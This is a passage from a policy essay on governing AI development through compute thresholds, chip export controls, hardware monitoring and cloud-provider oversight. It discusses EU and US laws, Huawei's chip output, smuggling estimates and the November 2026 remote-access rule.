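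Some dangerous models need very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which supports thresholds, gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers reversed its goal to seek the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, in less than six hours. The biology threshold in Executive Order 14110 was a thousand times lower than the general one, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

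The article's reply is that the threshold should work as a filter. Crossing it would lead to tests and reports, and these would show whether the model is dangerous. Compute suits that first step because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can in principle verify it afterwards, whereas nobody can test what a model does until the model exists. Very large models also deserve attention because some of their abilities are hard to predict. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, for instance, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. (Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored.)

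Using a threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some testing and paperwork. It doesn't address the dangerous models that the filter misses. A government needs other rules for those, such as separate thresholds for biology or controls on dangerous materials, though a small enough model will fall below any threshold that is practical to enforce.

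Thresholds based on training compute also miss compute spent after training. A user can ask a model the same question many times and keep the best answer, or have it reason for longer, and neither adds to the training total. According to the same article, many techniques applied after pretraining improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

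Current laws partly address this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they don't count the extra computing that users do. This omission matters more for people with many machines than for people with one. A model is trained once, but twenty times as much reasoning has to be computed again for every answer, and a gaming card is already slow on long tasks. Someone who wanted this kind of improvement at scale would need a data centre.

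Distillation is harder to deal with. The European total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training text, but Recital 111 does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated the text. A student model can therefore stay far below the threshold when its teacher was far above it. An earlier State Senate version of New York's RAISE Act closed this gap by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The definition had no minimum size, so it would have covered a small model distilled on a home computer, although the main duties were for large developers. The final version dropped the clause.

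California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a new covered model. That threshold was so high that it would have affected only very large companies.

### Changing the number, or regulating the company

Governments can also revise a threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act when changes in methods or hardware make this necessary. It had not done so by July 2026, although Ansari cites researchers who recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

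In California, New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. New York's regulator will include any recommended changes in its yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency will do so in its reports from 2029. The 180-day wait of the 1990s suggests how awkward it can be when a regulator sees that a threshold is wrong but has to wait for legislators.

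Meanwhile the number of companies above the threshold grows. When Biden signed his order, no known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. Less than two years later xAI released Grok 4, which used about five times as many. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those would be well behind the frontier by then. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically, such as one covering a fixed top percentage of each year's models.

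Rules based on the company avoid some of this work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating firms by how much they spend on AI research and development rather than by the properties of each model. The same company usually pretrains a large model, distils smaller ones from it and decides how much computing to use on each answer, so a rule that covers the company covers all three. It can also cover risks from models the company uses internally and never releases.

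The revenue tests in the American laws are weaker than this proposal because they apply on top of the compute threshold. The main duties apply only to a company with both a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts small firms, but it can't bring in a rich company whose dangerous model is below the compute threshold. A spending test used alone could cover such a company, but no test of company size would cover a volunteer network or a person at home.

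### An old capability below the line

Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations as the European threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which does much better than GPT-4 on standard tests of science and mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that its training took just under half as many operations as the threshold. The presumption tied to the threshold would therefore apply to GPT-4 but not to the more capable gpt-oss-120B.

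The same could happen to today's frontier models. Suppose a model on the scale of Grok 4 has an ability that worries a government. If the compute needed to reproduce that ability falls threefold a year, another developer could match it after two years with about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the American threshold but above the European one. If it falls tenfold a year, the figure would be 5 × 10²⁴, below both.

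Whether this is a failure depends on what the threshold is for. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the law covers the most advanced models at a given time, and that the set of covered models may change as the state of the art moves and society adapts. On that view, the later model matters less because governments and companies have had two years to study what the first one could do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly argues that careful developers at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before an ability spreads.

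That works for an ability people can defend against, such as finding flaws in software that its makers can then repair. It works much less well for detailed help with making a biological weapon, which could be just as dangerous two years later and would by then be available to more people. The European Commission could designate the later model despite its low training compute, if it knew the model existed. The American state laws include no such power. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

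A government could keep pace by lowering the threshold, but only for a limited time. It would also have to ignore the case for raising the threshold, since the present ones will soon cover many models behind the frontier. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ and was divided by three each year would fall below the largest decentralised runs so far within five years. In a little over nine years, it would reach the amount of computation that one of today's gaming cards can do in a year. That would take less than six years if methods improved sixfold a year and the threshold fell to match.

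## Chips as a point of control

Contrary to part of Premise 4, the law can reach consumer hardware through its suppliers. The company that makes nearly all data-centre AI chips also makes the processors in current gaming cards and Macs, so a law that acted through manufacturers could cover those too. Governments have left consumer hardware alone largely by choice. American export controls on China are the main working example of a limit on AI chips. They have helped keep China's supply of compute far below America's, although smugglers may have provided a third of what China has.

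### From lithography machine to finished chip

Very few companies can make an AI chip, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make processors designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that is the most expensive part of the finished AI chip. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in one package.

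| Stage | Suppliers for AI chips | What gaming cards and Apple's chips share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | The same machines |
| Chip manufacture (foundries) | TSMC for nearly all, China's SMIC for Huawei | TSMC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for most HBM | Other types of memory, mostly from the same companies |
| Design | Mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia and AMD design gaming cards, and Apple designs its own chips |

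If a government stopped TSMC from making advanced processors, it would halt production of the next iPhone as well as the next AI chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a narrower target because gaming cards and Macs use cheaper memory. Limiting HBM would hold back AI chips while leaving laptops on sale, but it would still have side effects. When demand for AI chips exceeded the memory supply in 2025, prices also rose for phones, cars and game consoles.

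### The world stock and its growth

A limit on manufacturing affects only chips that don't exist yet. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that these chips had a higher combined speed than 15 million H100s. These totals leave out gaming cards and Macs because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI accelerators.

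The stock of AI chips is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia alone will ship an estimated 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than The Decoder's figure for the total in use at the start of the year. At this rate of growth, rules that apply only to new chips soon cover most of the world's AI compute. If a law stopped production instead, only the existing chips would be left, and they would remain useful for years.

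Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### How the export rules define a chip

The Commerce Department's original October 2022 rule covered chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it in China. In October 2023 the department replaced the test of link speed with two other tests.

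Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Chips generally work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is similar at any precision. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The rule covers any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more.

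Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule covers a data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 if it also scores at least 1,600. Without this second test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that each scored below the limit but together matched the performance of a large one.

Neither test measures memory, which often limits how fast a model generates text. Nvidia's H20, another chip made to comply with the rules, had a low score but very fast memory, and Chinese companies bought about $18 billion worth. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and relented in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip.

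In January 2026, the department relaxed its policy and added memory bandwidth to the test. It now considers licences for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to show, among other things, that American customers won't face a shortage, and sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory, falls within the limits. Its B300, whose memory moves 8,000 gigabytes per second, does not.

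### The exception for gaming cards

A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres needs no licence under these rules if it scores below 4,800. Above that, it needs a licence in principle but can qualify for an exception if the exporter notifies the government first. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, slower versions of its top cards, for China, and both score just under 4,800.

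*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines whether this exception undermines the controls. The study, published before GPT-5 came out, cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory and resellers stockpiling them. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. They have less memory bandwidth, and Nvidia's licence terms forbid their use in data centres, but IAPS thinks good engineers could manage the practical problems.

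To find out how much compute a determined buyer could collect, IAPS simulated purchases through 2035 under three assumptions:

- The buyer imports cards legally and tries not to provoke tighter rules. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking work.
- The buyer invests massively and keeps full access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because Washington would notice, and uses it as an upper limit.
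- Enforcement improves, so the buyer gets fewer cards legally and has to smuggle others.

A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of gaming cards within ten years, and better policy and enforcement would cut that number by about two-thirds. The stockpile would be large enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model on the scale that IAPS then expected of GPT-5. It would still fall short of the frontier, partly because data-centre chips train large models about three times as fast, a gap IAPS expects to grow to five times by 2035. It would also have at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips IAPS expected China to make itself. IAPS concludes that China would have little reason to use gaming cards if its own chip industry did well.

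The study recommends keeping the distinction between data-centre and other chips for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get round. It also recommends denying the exception for non-data-centre chips to blacklisted companies and to any future gaming card that suits large AI jobs.

A million gaming cards support premise 4 much better than a single laptop does. At the speed assumed earlier, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months if they worked together without losing efficiency. But an RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so a million would need more than 500 megawatts, plus cooling. Anyone running that many would be operating a large data centre, which is far easier to find than a computer in a bedroom.

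### What the controls have done to China's supply

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Those in its most powerful current series have about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In total computing power, Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

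Epoch AI traces the difference mainly to chipmaking machines and memory. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter constraint. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found a processor made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI says Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

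These controls on machines and memory seem harder to evade than the ban on finished chips. An EUV machine weighs 165 tons and comes from a single company, while a smuggler can move a few servers in an ordinary shipment. Huawei could smuggle more HBM, but Epoch AI calculates that even ten times China's 2028 supply would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's own accounts differ. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* relays a 2025 claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that the company could not make enough chips for its home market.

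Satellite pictures give a separate view of the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its buildings, worked out how much heat those could remove, and used that to estimate the power available to the computers. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the buildings contain. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

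We can't tell from one site how much of that gap the export controls caused. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If it uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, it has about four times as many chips as Horinger, and each is about three and a half times as fast as Horinger's average chip. The controls plausibly explain most of the difference in speed. The difference in number depends partly on how Huawei and its customers distribute their chips across the country, since Horinger has used only about 11% of the units sold of the most common model. Cottier and Bye's count also leaves out any American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

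The national figures are better evidence, but they also have several causes. China's foundries were behind TSMC before 2022. Epoch AI also blames unreliable software for Chinese developers' preference for Western chips, and Beijing's own limits on the H20 reduced supply further. But the controls may have strengthened Huawei's position at home. Epoch AI notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after official exports of the H20 paused.

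Opponents argue that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, replies that Huawei can't meet demand because it lacks the machines to make enough chips, and that Beijing is likely to guarantee buyers for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Council on Foreign Relations analysts calculate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Stratechery's *AI Chips* nevertheless supports the decision to allow H200 sales, as a return to long-standing American policy.

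A chip shortage does not necessarily prevent a country from training large models. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply that an H100 sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, Horinger could match Grok 4's training compute in about seven months if Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's. The controls put China behind in the number and maximum size of such runs, but they would not enforce a ban on training at the scale of 2025.

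### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the chips allegedly diverted according to indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusts this total for false claims, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. The central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, roughly agree, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the diverted chips and allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

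Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months, bundled into larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are small, but C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents.

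Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. A plea deal in a smaller case covers 1,776 H100s. If smuggling is this concentrated, investigators could stop much of it by watching a few large buyers. But large schemes are easier to detect, so small ones may be missing from the list.

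The other big case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so might be in China or in a warehouse, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

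In late October 2026, the newspaper reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties then pressed for tighter controls in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies.

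Official exports could have added more compute than smuggling did. Licensing records released in November show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If all of them matched the H200's speed, they would provide as much compute as Huawei's entire output for the year. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China in March. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments.

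A 3% leak is tolerable if the law is meant to keep one country behind another. It is a bigger problem for a ban on frontier training, because 660,000 H100-equivalents gathered in one place could match Grok 4's training compute in less than four weeks. But the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. Dealers in China can sell them legally. A worldwide ban would make that trade illegal everywhere, but it would also give people more reason to smuggle.

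### Following a chip after sale

Export controls apply when a chip is sold, but the chip can change owners many times afterwards. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). A registry would apply similar monitoring everywhere by recording the owner of every AI chip and requiring owners to report each sale. Since five companies hold 71% of the compute, a registry could cover most of it quickly, and inspectors could compare the entries with the chips on site. Nvidia found the shortfall at Megaspeed through this kind of count, though a registry can't show where a missing chip went.

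Location checks might help regulators track chips. A trusted server sends a request that only a particular chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 km from the server. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip was not in China. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing. An owner can also avoid it by keeping the chip offline, but a long absence would give inspectors a reason to visit. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

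Monitoring built into the hardware would go furthest, by counting a chip's operations or stopping it at a limit. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. On-chip metering falls under "requires R&D", which means that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. No single failure would defeat them all, but every block is physically exposed.
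- A separate processor in a sealed case would inspect everything going in and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.
- Manufacturers could adapt the counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because the counters are for debugging and an owner can reach them through the chip's firmware.

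Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If methods improve sixfold a year, a year of training on a gaming card will be enough to match today's 10²⁵ FLOP models before the meters are widespread. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meters.

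Nvidia objected to such ideas in August 2025, arguing that backdoors and remote off-switches would give hackers and hostile governments a way into important computers. The objection is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check, which doesn't need the power to shut a chip down. Foreign customers also worry that American-controlled monitoring would give the United States a hold over their data centres. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip. For a ban, as opposed to an export control, Ansari suggests using chips that show when somebody has tampered with them, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This is a more modest standard than making chips impossible to tamper with.

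### A desktop card near the speed of an H100

By the official score, an RTX 5090 has about 42% of the speed of an H100, and Nvidia sells other desktop cards, marketed for AI work, that are within about a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures. A law therefore can't rely on a vast difference in speed to separate the two kinds of hardware. The table shows four places where a law could draw the line. The last comes from the proposal, mentioned earlier, to limit individuals to eight unmonitored H100s.

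| Legal line | Status of one RTX 5090 | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Designed or marketed for data centres | Exempt | Data-centre buyers, but not the owner of a warehouse full of gaming cards |
| A score of 4,800 per chip | Covered | Everyone with a top gaming card |
| Memory faster than 2,000 GB/s | Exempt | Owners of H100s and similar chips |
| Eight H100-equivalents per owner | Exempt | Anyone with 19 or more RTX 5090s |

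A limit on each chip's speed would affect hobbyists long before it stopped a serious developer, who could buy many slower cards instead. It would also cover more ordinary machines over time, as the computer export limits of the 1990s did, though gaming cards have gained speed slowly so far. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card is only about a quarter faster than the RTX 4090 from 2022, while its B200 data-center chip is about two and a half times as fast as the H100.

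Memory speed separates today's consumer hardware from data-centre chips more cleanly, though not completely. The RTX 5090's memory moves 1,800 GB per second and the fastest Mac Studio's 1,200, compared with about 3,400 for the H100. But Huawei's Ascend 950PR, a data-centre chip, moves only 1,600 because Huawei couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR computes slightly faster than the RTX 5090 and has four times as much memory. A memory-speed threshold that exempted the RTX 5090 would also exempt half of Huawei's 2026 production, unless the law also considered how much memory a chip has or how many other chips it can link to.

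A limit on the total hardware each owner holds comes closest to what a restriction on large training runs needs. It would leave gamers and almost all Mac owners unaffected. Those affected would include university laboratories, animation studios and small AI companies, which could register or apply for a licence. Nineteen RTX 5090s have about as much total memory as eight H100s, but they would be considerably worse for training a large model because their memory is split into 32 GB pieces with slow links between them.

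Such a limit would be hardest to enforce on gaming cards. Shops don't record who owns them, people resell them freely, and cards already in homes have no location check. A government could require sellers to report bulk orders. That would expose somebody who ordered 500 cards from one distributor, but probably not somebody who bought them second-hand from 500 different people.

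## Cloud providers and data centres as points of control

After a manufacturer sells a chip, the law can still regulate the company that rents it out or the data centre that houses it. A cloud provider knows who its customers are and roughly what kind of work they are doing. Regulators can estimate from a data centre how much computing its owner could do. Both points of control count against premise 4 for frontier training, because few companies can supply that much compute and a site that large is hard to hide. These controls do not cover a gaming card at home, and they mostly miss a few hundred chips kept in the owner's building.

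### Four jobs for a cloud provider

AI developers often rent their chips because building a data centre costs so much up front. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use the companies renting out this hardware as intermediaries, much as they use airlines and banks. Airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, while banks must know who their customers are and act against illicit payments. The paper gives compute providers four roles.

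- Securing systems means protecting buildings and networks so that thieves can't copy a customer's weights or methods.
- Keeping records means storing basic facts, such as who used how much compute, so that investigators can later trace a model or an accident to a customer.
- Verifying means checking what customers claim, for example whether a developer that reported no training run above a legal threshold had in fact paid for one.
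- Enforcing means refusing or cutting off service, for instance to a developer without a required licence, or to an AI system that spreads between machines like a computer worm.

A cloud provider can enforce a restriction by stopping a training run halfway through, whereas a chip seller can't take back a gaming card it has sold.

Some developers use only their own data centres, so Heim and colleagues count any company that supplies large-scale compute as a provider, even when its only customer is itself. This prevents a developer from avoiding the rules by calling its use internal, but it also means the developer keeps records on itself. The proposal targets customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so someone renting one graphics card would notice no difference.

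### A customer check, step by step

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed compulsory identity checks on foreign cloud customers, similar to the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

1. The provider collects each applicant's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It doesn't have to ask for a national identity number, which the department thought would be too burdensome.
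2. If the applicant is a company, the provider collects the same details about its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it.
3. The provider works out whether the customer or any of these owners is foreign. If none is, the check ends there, unless a foreign owner joins later or the customer resells the service to a foreigner.
4. The provider examines documents or other evidence about foreign customers and owners until it has a "reasonable belief" about who they are.
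5. If it can't establish this, it follows its own written procedure, which may mean refusing the account or monitoring it while it keeps trying, and eventually closing it. It also needs a way to help honest customers who fail the check.
6. If the provider knows, or thinks it highly probable, that a foreign customer is training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it reports the customer and the training run to the government.

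Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to check their own customers in the same way.

The third step depends on information from the applicant, and the department asked the public whether this would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans. A company with five equal owners has none above 25%, so the provider would have to find out who controls it. Some commenters on an earlier outline predicted that skilled attackers would avoid identification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued that good security practices would prevent more abuse than identity checks. These objections apply more strongly to a hacker who rents one server under a false name than to a developer who has to pay for thousands of chips for months.

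The proposal was both too broad and too narrow for controlling AI development. It required identity checks for accounts of any size, even free trials, so providers would have collected details about huge numbers of people who never train a model. Yet it did not require providers to verify American customers, and it left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

The Department of Commerce never put these checks into effect. The duty to report training runs lost its legal basis when Executive Order 14110 ended, although the identity checks were also based on a 2021 order. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed, not enacted, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, reached Congress in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud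 Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### What the provider can see

An outside observer cannot tell whether Koonin's rented cluster is training a model or forecasting the weather, but the company that owns it knows more. To bill a customer, the provider has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, reaching the European training threshold would take about 8 million chip-hours, and matching Grok 4's training compute would take about 400 million. A provider would almost certainly notice a customer using that much.

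Chip-hours give only a rough count of operations, because Meta's chips sustained about a third of their rated speed and another customer's might sustain more or less. But providers also have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use these data to measure compute use and distinguish large-scale training from inference. A big training run typically keeps the same linked chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from users' questions rises and falls through the day.

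This argument concerns feasibility and is based on data that providers already hold. A customer might disguise a training run or split it between accounts, and the paper lists resistance to such evasion among the unsolved research problems.

Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't tell what text a model is learning from or whether it has undergone a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, in which hardware keeps a customer's data sealed even from the machine's owner, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, a provider could help enforce a limit on training compute, but not a rule about what a model can do.

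### Renting chips that a customer may not buy

American export law long restricted buying chips but not renting them. The government advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It therefore seemed that Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could still use them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

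In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned suppliers that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the department license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, as it does for exports. The bill had not become law by November, when the department issued a rule of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

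The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give these customers more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score used in export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. That many chips would perform roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just under the European threshold.

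Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when an operator starts using existing chips for a restricted customer, even if somebody else imported them. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for restricted companies, so those companies can't get around it by hiring a middleman to do the training.

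The Commerce Department has few direct powers over a cloud company in Malaysia, but that company needs American chips. The rule uses this dependence to bring back a version of the customer check. Suppliers have to get records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers and their ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, as well as who signed the contract.

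An exception covers computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A company can use the exception only if it knows that the customer is doing nothing else with the chips, which requires the kind of knowledge about workloads that Heim and colleagues discuss.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bureau now also says its 2023 rules already barred some rentals to Chinese companies, a claim that surprised the industry. Congress could settle part of the question by passing the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which Lau and colleagues report would also ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

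Even if the rule survives in court, it restricts customers only by nationality, so an American company can still rent a hundred thousand chips to train a model without asking anyone for permission. The rule is evidence that a government can reach cloud providers abroad through their suppliers, but nobody yet knows how well the providers will obey. Some may be unreliable intermediaries, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

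### Why a frontier data centre is hard to hide

At the speed Meta achieved, a developer would need about 170,000 H100s to match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. Those chips would draw more than 210 megawatts by Sastry and colleagues' figures, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Supplying that much power usually requires new transmission equipment or an on-site power station, and the electricity company knows the site's location.

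Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. The operator has to remove that heat with large cooling units, which usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Even if the computers were underground, the operator would still have to release 210 megawatts of heat somewhere.

Satellite pictures are better for finding a site than for measuring it. Cottier and Bye's upper estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times the lower one. An inspector could use such a rough estimate to decide where to go, but not to show whether an operator has exceeded a limit by 20%. Electricity records or a count of the chips inside would be more precise.

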